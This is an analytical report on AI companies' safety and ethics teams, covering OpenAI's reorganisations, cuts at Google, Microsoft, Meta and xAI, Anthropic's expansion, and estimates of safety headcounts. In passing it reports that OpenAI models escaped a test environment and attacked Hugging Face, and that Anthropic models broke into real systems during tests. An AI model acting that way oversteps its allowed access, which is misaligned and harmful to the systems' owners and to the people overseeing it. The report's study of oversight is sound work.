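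OpenAI had set up Mission Alignment a month earlier. On 25 September 2024, the day Murati resigned, Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead the team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's mission. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a more ambitious description from OpenAI, that the team worked to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The team had seven employees, who could hardly have done that for every model OpenAI built, so Platformer's description is probably closer to their daily work.

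OpenAI closed the team in early 2026, after about 16 months. It confirmed to Ropek that the members had moved to other roles, and Achiam became "chief futurist". In July 2026, Achiam announced he was leaving the company after nine years.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but the teams differed despite their similar names. Superalignment was more than three times as large, ran technical experiments and had been publicly promised computing power. When OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, it lost a small group of internal advocates, which matters less than losing a research programme like Superalignment.

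### The merger of safety and research

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and head of alignment, and made her vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change to staff in a memo that Zeff, a reporter at Wired, obtained.

Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, told colleagues that week that he was leaving. He had worked on model alignment, training methods that reward a model for following written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams under the old structure, took over as interim head, reporting to Glaese. By mid-August, OpenAI was calling Jain its "head of safety".

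The merger probably made the safety teams less independent, but it is hard to tell by how much. Glaese comes from alignment research rather than sales or product, so she presumably understands the safety staff's concerns. The Next Web counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead. If that is right, the teams had less independence to lose than the word "merger" suggests.

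Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams at OpenAI, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Several business executives left around the same time, as OpenAI prepared to go public. One of Axios' sources described the wider run of departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Axios doesn't say whether the source was including the safety leaders.

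### The only dedicated ethicist

Chloé Bakalar, previously chief ethicist at Meta, joined OpenAI as AI ethics lead in August 2025 and left in July 2026 without a public announcement. She worked mainly on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI and whether machines might be conscious, according to the Financial Times article *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. A person familiar with the role told the newspaper that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it had not replaced her.

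OpenAI answered that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI" and that several research teams deal with ethical questions as they build models. Bakalar had made a similar point at a conference, saying that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no single person should be an AI developer's "moral centre". But she was arguing against leaving ethics to one specialist, not for having no specialists.

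A single post is a poor measure of all the ethics work at a company this size. OpenAI's policy staff do some of the work that ethics teams do elsewhere, such as deciding how a chatbot should treat vulnerable users. That group had also lost a leader. Andrea Vallone, who ran model policy and helped shape how ChatGPT responds to people in mental distress, announced her departure in November 2025, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI seeks new safety chief amid lawsuits and staff exits*.

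### Preparedness and its heads

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in late 2023 to test its models for catastrophic risks and design safeguards. The original Preparedness Framework covered hacking, persuasion, models' ability to act on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current version has two risk levels, High and Critical, and development may have to pause if a model reaches Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as High for hacking, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

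The team supplied much of the evidence for these ratings, but the Safety Advisory Group had the last word on them.

The leadership of Preparedness changed often:

- **Aleksander Mądry, late 2023 to July 2024.** Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team. OpenAI then moved him to another research job, as Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, reported. The new job was on AI reasoning.
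- **Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, July 2024 to about March 2025.** He at first shared oversight with Lilian Weng, then the head of safety systems, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the team from day to day. He left to become an "intern" on a healthcare team at OpenAI and later led recruiting.
- **No head, about March 2025 to February 2026.** Agarwal chaired the Safety Advisory Group and ran the governance of safety.
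- **Dylan Scandinaro, February to July 2026.** OpenAI hired him from an AGI safety job at its main rival, as *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic* reported.

The post was therefore empty for roughly ten of the team's first 32 months. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, learned of Quiñonero Candela's move in April 2025 from his LinkedIn page. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter that the company had brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders would serve one-year terms to combine continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". The spokesperson also said several teams now shared the preparedness work.

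That arrangement did not last. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, Fortune (2025) reported. Altman warned applicants that it would be a "stressful job". The advertisement suggests that OpenAI had come to think the shared work needed one person in charge, though the company may also have wanted to reassure critics amid lawsuits and bad publicity.

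### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added an OpenAI spokesperson's denial on 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

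Both sides agree that OpenAI has divided the work by subject, with different people responsible for hacking and for biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's statement also mentions a lead for AI self-improvement and says that all these leads report to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job over the change. Scandinaro stayed at the company and now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, which is narrower than his old job.

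They disagree on whether what remains is a team. Preparedness seems to have ended if a team is a group with its own head and a shared remit, since OpenAI's statement names no successor to Scandinaro. OpenAI is right that the team still exists if the word means the people who test for catastrophic risk, whichever group they work in. The company had already spread this work across several teams in 2025 without anyone announcing the end of Preparedness, so both sides could be describing the same facts.

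It would help to know whether the subject leads share a budget, whether the same people still work together, and who combines their findings. Suppose a model falls just below the Critical level for both hacking and self-improvement. Each lead could correctly report that the model had passed, even though the combination was more dangerous than either result suggested. Someone has to consider both results together, and formally that could be Jain or the Safety Advisory Group, but Jain is also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

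The Next Web goes too far in its criticism of the new structure. It writes that Preparedness used to decide whether a model was Critical, and that people in the teams shipping the product now decide. But the framework gave that judgement to the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI says the subject leads report to the head of safety. However, OpenAI has lost a senior person who worked only on catastrophic risk.

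OpenAI could still detect a serious risk and act on it about a week after the reported closure, when it restricted work on Astra. But staff may well have prepared or run the relevant tests under the old structure, and one decision made so soon afterwards is weak evidence of how the new structure will work in a year.

### OpenAI's case for integration

OpenAI has defended these changes with much the same argument since 2024. It says safety staff achieve more when they work inside model development than when they check the finished model.

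Chen gave the fullest version of this argument in July 2026. He told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Zeff, he said integration would give safety staff an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". Brockman made the same case for the changes to Preparedness. He said more capable technology needed "more robust" safeguards and the new structure would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

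The argument about timing is a good one. If a company releases a model every eight weeks and a full set of safety tests takes three, testers who first see the model when it is finished must delay every launch by three weeks or cut the tests short. Testers who work with the developers can start on unfinished versions. If they find in the second week that some of the training data teaches the model to design toxins, the developers can remove that data. If they find this in the eighth week, the developers may have to choose between delaying the launch and adding a filter that users will try to get around.

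A separate team has other weaknesses. The Next Web, which is otherwise critical of OpenAI, points out that a central risk team can become a place where warnings get filed and forgotten, and that its members may know the models less well than the people who build them. Many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for these reasons. Working within engineering teams may also let safety staff influence small choices about data and training that would never reach a release committee.

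But none of this explains why the safety staff should report to the head of research. OpenAI could put testers next to the developers, let them see every version of a model, and still have them report to someone with no stake in finishing it on time. Chen's point about coordination comes closest to a reason, since a shared boss can quickly settle disagreements between safety and research.

That speed can reduce oversight. If the heads of safety and research are equals and cannot agree, they have to take the dispute to the chief executive or the board. If both answer to Glaese, she can weigh the danger against the delay herself, and her superiors may never hear about the dispute. This would matter less if safety staff could take an objection directly to the Safety Advisory Group or to Kolter's committee, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they can in its statements on the merger.

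OpenAI also offers no example of a decision that came out differently because safety staff were involved earlier. There may be many unreported ones, since companies rarely publicise the models they nearly got wrong. The closest thing to a test of earlier involvement was the period in 2025 when several teams shared the preparedness work, which ended with OpenAI looking for one person to lead it.

### Numbers, shares and authority

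The changes at OpenAI look quite different depending on whether "reduction" refers to the number of oversight staff or to their independent authority.

| Change | Number of staff | Independent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment closed, May 2024 | Both leaders left; OpenAI moved the remaining members | Fell: the team lost control of its research agenda |
| Safety and Security Committee created, May 2024 | Little or no effect | Rose, especially after Altman left the committee |
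| AGI Readiness closed, October 2024 | Its leader left; OpenAI moved the others | Fell, though the team had no known power over releases |
| Preparedness work shared out, by April 2025 | The head moved to other work | Mixed: the Safety Advisory Group gained, the team lost its head |
| Mission Alignment closed, early 2026 | No immediate fall; seven people moved | Fell slightly |
| Safety merged into research, July 2026 | The head of safety systems left; an interim head replaced him | Probably fell, though staff may see models earlier |
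| Ethics lead left, July 2026 | Fell from one dedicated ethicist to none | Fell |
| Preparedness duties divided by subject, July 2026 | No reported job losses | Probably fell: no separate head |

The table omits the share of staff because the change is clear only for the ethicist's departure, when the share fell to zero. Calculating it for the other cases would require knowing how many people did safety work before and after each change and how fast the whole company was growing.

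Even the column on numbers depends on what people did after OpenAI reassigned them. A Superalignment researcher who moved to testing new models for deception would still be doing safety work, but if that researcher moved to making ChatGPT faster, OpenAI would have one fewer safety researcher even though no one had left the company. OpenAI has said it reassigned people from Superalignment and Mission Alignment, but reports of those closures do not show how many stayed in safety work.

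The evidence for a loss of authority is stronger, although it concerns the teams more than the bodies above them. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee kept their formal powers through all the changes of 2026, but they depend on staff to find problems and report them candidly. More of those staff now work for managers who are also responsible for finishing models.

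## Case record: Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

Google, Microsoft and Meta had all broken up ethics teams or lost those teams' leaders before OpenAI closed Superalignment, and xAI lost the co-founder in charge of safety in early 2026. Anthropic has mostly done the opposite, moving engineers into security and safety work. OpenAI's record is therefore fairly typical, except that the earlier cuts fell on ethics staff at companies that had not yet made AGI their stated goal.

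### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Ethical AI, a Google research team that studied the social effects of AI, including Google's own. Gebru was known for showing that facial recognition works better on white people than on Black people. In 2020, they worked on a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google executives told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the names of Google staff. Fortune (2021) reported that in early December, Gebru said Google had fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

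In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its network and began an investigation. It fired her on 19 February. According to VentureBeat, a spokesperson said a review had confirmed "multiple violations of our code of conduct". Mitchell had earlier told the company in an email that firing Gebru was a terrible decision.

The day before it fired Mitchell, Google put Marian Croak, a vice-president, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI. Ten teams working on ethics, fairness and accessibility, including Ethical AI, moved under Croak, who reported to Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, according to KTVZ's *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team*. The reorganisation took Ethical AI away from Samy Bengio, a manager whom Gebru and Mitchell considered an ally, and he resigned that April, Fortune (2021) reported.

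Google never closed the team, but within about four months the team lost both its leaders and the manager above them. Losing independence probably mattered more than losing staff, because researchers with no say over product releases influence a company mainly through what they publish, and the dispute began when executives objected to a paper.

In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200, which implies that it had about 100. Croak gave no deadline or funding details. A year later, some former team members told Tech Brew (2022) that they had seen little progress. Former staff cannot easily know how many people remain on the team, but Google could have responded with a figure.

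In April 2023 Google merged its main AI research group, Google Brain, with DeepMind. Wired reported in January 2024 that Google had split up Responsible Innovation, a separate group that checked new products against the company's AI principles, and moved most of its members to the trust and safety department. In April 2024 Google moved the responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. OpenAI has given the same reason for merging its own teams.

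Google DeepMind has more formal structure for safety than the old Ethical AI team had for ethics. In 2025 it described a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against the company's principles, and an AGI Safety Council, which is led by co-founder Shane Legg and covers extreme risks. The leaders of its AGI safety and alignment team wrote in 2024 that the team had grown by 39% the year before. Some of the company's safety researchers have since left, including Alex Turner. Outsiders can't easily tell whether either council has stopped a release. Google seems to have added staff who study catastrophic risk while its ethics staff lost their leaders and changed departments.

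### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

There is unusually good evidence of Microsoft's motive because Platformer, a technology newsletter, obtained a recording of a manager explaining the decision to shrink the Ethics and Society team. In 2020 the team had about 30 employees, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote Microsoft's principles, and Ethics and Society showed product teams how to apply them. The team also wrote rules where none existed and designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, that helped designers imagine how a product might do harm.

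In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and transferred most of the others elsewhere in the company. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told them that the pressure from Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly was "very very high". One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying the company had already harmed society. Montgomery said the pressures remained the same, but promised that the team was "evolving" rather than going away. On 6 March 2023, Microsoft told the remaining members on a video call that it was eliminating the team.

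The closure was part of a round of 10,000 layoffs, but saving money is a poor explanation for it. Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, far more than the salaries of seven people. Montgomery's explanation, speed, is more convincing. The managers may also have concluded that a team of seven could no longer do much. Its members had said that the October cut made their plans hard to carry out.

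Microsoft answered that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years, across its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI. In May 2023 it put the total at nearly 350, with 129 of them working on it full time. This may well be true, and it doesn't contradict the former employees, who complained about losing a group that could look across products and tell a product team something it didn't want to hear.

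Even before the final cut, the team could object to a product but could not stop Microsoft from releasing it, so the closure removed only a source of advice. In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from written descriptions. The team's researchers had found that a short request with an artist's name could produce images almost impossible to tell apart from that artist's work. They proposed blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for the work of artists whose names people searched for. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a handful of countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be accurate if Microsoft made other changes.

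Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team but kept the Office of Responsible AI. More than two and a half years later, in November 2025, it announced a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman. It is unclear whether the Office of Responsible AI could stop one of that team's models.

### Meta's responsible AI and risk reviewers

Meta has cut three groups. The first was Responsible Innovation, whose job was to consider the possible harms of Meta's products. Meta closed it in September 2022, a year after a vice-president had publicly praised it, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022).

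The Responsible AI team lasted a little longer. McKay writes in *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team* that Meta set it up in 2019 to make sure that its AI was fair and safe. Business Insider reported that layoffs earlier in 2023 had badly depleted the team and that it had little autonomy, since it had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could put its ideas into practice.

In a document prepared for the British government's AI Safety Summit in early November 2023, Meta wrote that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team". Less than three weeks after the summit, The Information reported that Meta had split up the team. Most members went to the division that builds generative AI products, and some went to AI infrastructure. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) reported that the purpose was to put more resources into generative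 AI. Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill said the company would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the former members would keep supporting such work across Meta, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*.

It is unclear from Carvill's statement how much of the work continued, as it was with OpenAI's reassignments. Meta's assurance to the British government looks worse in hindsight. It may have been true when written, but it gave little sign that the team would soon disappear.

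Meta's later cuts affected people with more power. Since a 2019 privacy settlement with American regulators, Meta had run a large programme in which staff reviewed new features for privacy risks and other harms, and no feature could reach users without their approval. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its feature and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team would then check for itself that it had met them.

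Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complicated ones. This argument has some merit, because reviewers who don't have to approve minor design changes have more time for products such as a chatbot aimed at teenagers. But NPR's documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The system also depends on engineers' answers to the questionnaire. They won't mention a danger they haven't noticed, but a human reviewer might have asked about it.

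In October 2025 Meta laid off some of its risk staff and told them that automation meant it needed fewer people. It separately cut about 600 jobs in its AI division the same week. The risk layoffs reduced the number of reviewers and their authority. This was the clearest loss of internal oversight among Meta's cuts, because the reviewers, unlike the Responsible AI team, had been able to hold back a product. However, most of the reviewers' work concerned ordinary features of Facebook and Instagram and had little to do with frontier models.

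### xAI

The evidence about xAI comes mainly from former employees. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure on 10 February 2026, a day after another co-founder, Tony Wu, announced his. Fortune (2026) reported that six of the 12 founders had left by then, five of them within a year, and that at least six other researchers had left in the preceding weeks.

Elon Musk said that xAI had parted with some people in a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution". But two former employees told The Verge that staff had grown disillusioned with the company's neglect of safety and its interest in sexual content for its chatbot, Grok. One said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, and one called safety a "dead org" at xAI. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* summarised their account, and Futurism's *Safety Last* repeated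 the "dead org" remark. Several outlets carried these remarks, but all of them relied on The Verge's article and its two anonymous sources.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, made a similar complaint in a lawsuit against the company in June 2026. He alleged that xAI had fired him the previous September for raising concerns about Grok. He was due to give xAI's leaders a presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The lawsuit gives only Kim's side, but he made the claim under his own name and will have to defend it in court.

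Musk answered the criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job, as MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) reported. OpenAI said much the same about ethics when its only dedicated ethicist left, and Montgomery told Microsoft's team that its work would continue within the product teams. The principle is reasonable for a company that also employs specialists. Without them, it is hard to check whether the company follows it, because no particular person is responsible if the work doesn't get done.

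xAI differs from Microsoft and Meta in an important respect. Those companies built up ethics teams and later took them apart, while the former employees describe a company that gave safety little weight in the first place. If they are right, xAI had less oversight to lose. Ba's departure was still a loss of authority, although somebody who runs research as well as safety has two jobs that can conflict.

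### Anthropic

Anthropic is the most useful comparison because it shares OpenAI's ambition and many of its commercial pressures. If those pressures were enough to shrink a company's safety staff, Anthropic's should be shrinking too.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to former staff interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. It now employs more than 5,000 people. It almost certainly has more safety staff than in 2021, but they make up a smaller share of the company, because a company that starts as a group of safety researchers has to hire for other roles, such as sales, as it becomes a business. Three former employees and two other people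 familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to maintain its safety culture as it grew.

Anthropic has also merged teams. On 11 March 2026, a date given in eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*, it launched the Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, a co-founder. The institute combined and expanded three research groups:

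- the Frontier Red Team, which pushes models to the limits of what they can do
- Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI and is the closest thing Anthropic has to an ethics team
- Economic Research, which follows the effects on jobs and the economy

Anthropic's internal think tank began with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, and recruited a former research director from Google DeepMind and an economist who had worked at OpenAI.

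Anthropic put its testers in the same institute as its economists. Critics might well have called the same change at OpenAI the end of another safety team, but it looks more benign at Anthropic because the groups were growing and their new head was a founder. Still, the change did not obviously give the groups more authority. Anthropic describes the institute's goal as telling the world what the company is learning, and promises only that the findings will inform how the company acts. It does not mention any role for the institute in deciding whether to release a model.

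The same announcement said that Anthropic's public policy team was growing quickly under a new head, Sarah Heck, and would open an office in Washington. This growth is weak evidence of stronger oversight, because policy staff argue for Anthropic's positions on export controls and energy prices as well as on safety, and hiring more of them doesn't mean that more people are checking its models.

The reassignments of engineers are better evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026. Security staff mainly protect a company's systems and stop people stealing its models, so they are not all oversight staff, but the two jobs now overlap. That July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins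 to both poor security and the models' own behaviour.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that more than 100 additional engineers would move to Anthropic's safety team. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, he also said the company would delay the first long stretch of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks so that engineers could develop better safeguards. The additional engineers and the existing safety team together come to about 250 people, or roughly 5% of the workforce. Microsoft and Meta, by contrast, had moved ethics staff into product teams.

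Anthropic's second move is still only a plan, as were Google's 200 ethics researchers and OpenAI's 20% of computing power. Anthropic's promise is easier to keep because the engineers already work there, but a good product engineer doesn't become an alignment researcher just by changing teams, and the company could move them back when the next launch is late.

Anthropic's safety researchers are less separate from development than one might expect. Its Alignment team develops methods and data for training Claude, and also tests whether Claude is honest and harmless. OpenAI defends this kind of integration, which its critics attack. It may work better at Anthropic because the leaders are more sympathetic to safety work, but the protection would then come from those leaders rather than from the structure.

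Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that picks most of the company's directors. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a particular release, which is a more direct power than choosing directors. Semafor reported that Anthropic has also dropped a pledge to stop training if safety research fell too far behind. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026.

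Amodei's account of Anthropic suggests why it has kept investing in safety staff despite the pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented people and rivals copy the practices to compete. When candidates join because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. If this is right, safety staff help Anthropic recruit, and cutting them would hurt the company more than it hurt Microsoft to lose seven people unknown to most customers.

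Amodei says rivals almost always become more interested in such practices once a few job candidates have mentioned them. The staffing record only modestly supports this. OpenAI hired its last head of preparedness from Anthropic, but divided his duties among several people within six months. xAI does not seem to have competed on such practices at all.

### Which came first, the cuts or the goal

The cuts at Google and Microsoft can't have followed from a company-wide plan to build AGI, since neither company had announced one. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had pursued AGI since its founding in 2010, but Gebru and Mitchell worked in a different part of Google. Microsoft was funding OpenAI's pursuit of AGI and wasn't free to pursue AGI alone until the two companies signed a new contract in October 2025.

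Meta split up its Responsible AI team two months before Mark Zuckerberg announced, in January 2024, that the company would try to build general intelligence. Its leaders may already have had that goal in mind when they split up the team, but the reason they gave at the time, work on generative AI products, is enough to explain the decision. xAI had the goal from the start. Musk said in 2023 that it would try to build a "good AGI".

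| Change | Reason the company gave | What fell | AGI as the company's stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Ethical AI loses its leaders, 2020–21 | A disputed resignation; breaches of the code of conduct | Mainly authority | Only at DeepMind, then a separate unit |
| Microsoft: Ethics and Society cut, then eliminated, 2022–23 | Speed; product teams would take over the work | The team's numbers, and authority | No, though its partner OpenAI had it |
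| Meta: Responsible AI split up, 2023 | More resources for generative AI | Mainly authority | Not yet; announced two months later |
| Meta: risk reviewers laid off, 2025 | Automation | Numbers and authority | Yes |
| xAI: head of research and safety leaves, 2026 | Reorganisation for speed | Authority; numbers unclear | Yes |
| Anthropic: engineers reassigned, 2026 | Better security and safeguards | No clear fall; numbers rose | Yes, as "powerful AI" |

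A company can therefore cut its ethics staff without having AGI as a goal. Anthropic's record suggests that having the goal doesn't force a company to cut its safety staff either, at least so far. The most common stated reason for the cuts is speed, which Montgomery cited in 2022 and Musk in 2026. OpenAI also cited its faster releases when it merged safety with research. Competition to sell generative AI could have led companies both to weaken their ethics teams and to adopt more ambitious goals, without either causing the other.

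Comparing companies that pursue AGI with those that don't is biased, because a company that has never taken AGI seriously has no AGI safety team to close. Cuts to such teams can therefore occur only at companies with the goal, whatever the reason for the cuts. Ethics teams are a fairer test because both kinds of company had them, and both kinds cut them back.

The goal may not have caused the early cuts, but Meta and Microsoft had already moved much of their ethics work into product teams by the time they set out to build general intelligence and superintelligence.

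## Counts of safety staff, vacancies and publications

When a company closes a team, other people may carry on its work, so several outsiders have tried to measure oversight more directly by counting staff, job advertisements and research papers. None of these counts shows an absolute fall in safety staff across the industry, but they largely omit ethics staff and don't follow the same jobs at the same companies from year to year. On the best reading of the figures, OpenAI and Anthropic employ more safety staff than in early 2023, but those staff make up a smaller share of each company.

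### Safety staff at four companies

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so about 3.4% of them worked full time on safety.

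Olson called this a "rough estimate". Mentat points out that she did not disclose her method or her definition of "safety", either of which could greatly change the result. For example, a count of alignment researchers alone would be much lower than one that also included policy staff and people who investigate misuse.

The total also combines very different companies. Mentat puts OpenAI at about 200 and xAI at two or three, which leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. That looks low, because Anthropic's safety team alone had about 150 people before the transfers that Dario Amodei announced in November 2026. If it was already that size in March, Google DeepMind would have had only about 20. Either Anthropic's team grew quickly during the year or Olson left out some people whom the companies would include.

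The OpenAI figure has better support. Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's Safety and Security Committee, described its safety groups in court in the spring of 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's future. Field (2026), in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, reported that Kolter listed:

- safety systems, which works on guardrails and tests
- preparedness
- alignment
- model policy, which writes the rules for how OpenAI's models should behave
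- other teams that carry out investigations

This broad definition covers people who write rules for ordinary conversations with ChatGPT as well as those who test whether models would help with biological weapons. Kolter also said other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness, which implies that OpenAI had dropped the rest. He gave this evidence before the company reorganised its safety teams in July, so the number may have changed since.

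OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by the technology analyst Evans (2026), so 200 safety staff would be 4.4% of its workforce. If Olson used similar figures for OpenAI, the other three companies had about 173 safety staff among roughly 6,500 employees, or 2.7%. OpenAI would then have a larger share of its employees working on safety than the other three combined, although it has closed more safety teams than any of them. OpenAI's broad definition may explain part of the gap, but a list of closed teams is still a poor guide to how many people a company employs on safety.

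### Why number and share can move in opposite directions

A hypothetical company grows from 1,000 employees to 8,000, and its safety staff grow from 50 to 200. The number of safety staff quadruples, but their share of the workforce falls from 5% to 2.5%.

Whether the number of safety staff or their share of the workforce matters more depends on what they do. If a company still trains one big model a year, 200 people can test it far more thoroughly than 50 could, and the lower share does little harm. If it now releases a new product every week, the work has grown with the company and each reviewer has more to check. A falling share also tends to reduce safety staff's influence, because they attend a smaller proportion of meetings and a smaller proportion of managers have worked with them.

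The choice of starting date also affects how a change in staffing looks. If a company starts with 50 safety staff, grows to 200 and then cuts back to 150, a critic could correctly say that it cut a quarter of its safety staff, and the company that it has three times as many as when it started.

Something like this seems to have happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year. This is how many safety staff OpenAI would have needed at each point to match its share of March 2026:

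| Date | OpenAI's total staff | Safety staff at a 4.4% share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 375 | 17 |
| Later in 2023 | 770 | 34 |
| March 2026 | 4,500 | 200 |
| End of 2026, as planned | 8,000 | 356 |

OpenAI almost certainly had fewer than 200 safety staff in early 2023, because 200 would have been more than half the company. The number has therefore almost certainly risen since then, but safety staff have probably fallen as a share of all employees. By the end of 2023, OpenAI had the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members when it closed in May 2024, along with the new Preparedness team and the staff who handled ChatGPT's safety. Together they very likely numbered more than 34.

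Anthropic grew even faster. According to Pasricha, it had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 later that year. It now has more than 5,000. Before the latest transfers, its safety team of about 150 made up roughly 3% of the company. The share was surely higher when Anthropic had 300 employees, because 3% would have been only nine people and AI safety researchers founded the company. The number of safety staff has still risen, since the whole company had only 85 employees at the start of 2023.

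These are rough calculations from totals that different people compiled for different purposes. An error of 50 people in either safety figure would not change the direction, though a different definition of safety might. OpenAI's plan for 8,000 employees covered every department, according to Evans, so it may well have included more safety staff. The share would fall again unless OpenAI added about 156 of them.

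### The departures of 2024

The only large fall on record concerns a narrower group. Fortune reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. The estimate covered departures from a particular group of colleagues and did not allow for anyone OpenAI hired to replace them. If 10 of 20 researchers leave and the company hires 12, half the original staff have gone but the team has grown to 22.

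The departures mattered even if OpenAI filled every post, because a new researcher doesn't know which earlier warnings managers ignored or whom to persuade when a launch date is close.

There is no later count of the same group. The 200 people in Kolter's testimony include many whom Kokotajlo would not have counted, such as those who set rules for ChatGPT's everyday behaviour. OpenAI could therefore have lost much of its AGI safety staff in 2024 and still have had more safety staff overall two years later.

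### Growth outside the companies

The number of people working on AI safety outside the companies has grown. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical safety work grew from about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 600 in 2025, counting two people working half time as one. Non-technical work grew from about 100 to 500 over the same period, accounting for more than half of the total increase from 400 to 1,100.

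Growth curves fitted to the analysis's data show technical staff growing by 21% a year and technical organisations by 24%. At 21% a year, technical staff would double in a little over three and a half years. Because organisations have multiplied slightly faster than staff, the average organisation has become smaller, which is consistent with a field that has expanded partly through new small groups.

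The author estimated staff numbers partly from organisations' research agendas and publications, and counted teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Readers questioned the small numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The author agreed that they could be too low, especially if many employees work on safety only some of the time.

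If OpenAI's 200 safety staff all counted as technical, the company would account for a third of the 600 technical safety staff in the whole field. It seems more likely that Kolter and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* were counting different jobs.

The size of the field is a poor measure of internal oversight. When a researcher leaves OpenAI for a nonprofit, the field stays the same size, but OpenAI has one fewer person who can look at a model before release. Outside researchers can test a published model, but they usually cannot see its training data or ask for a delay.

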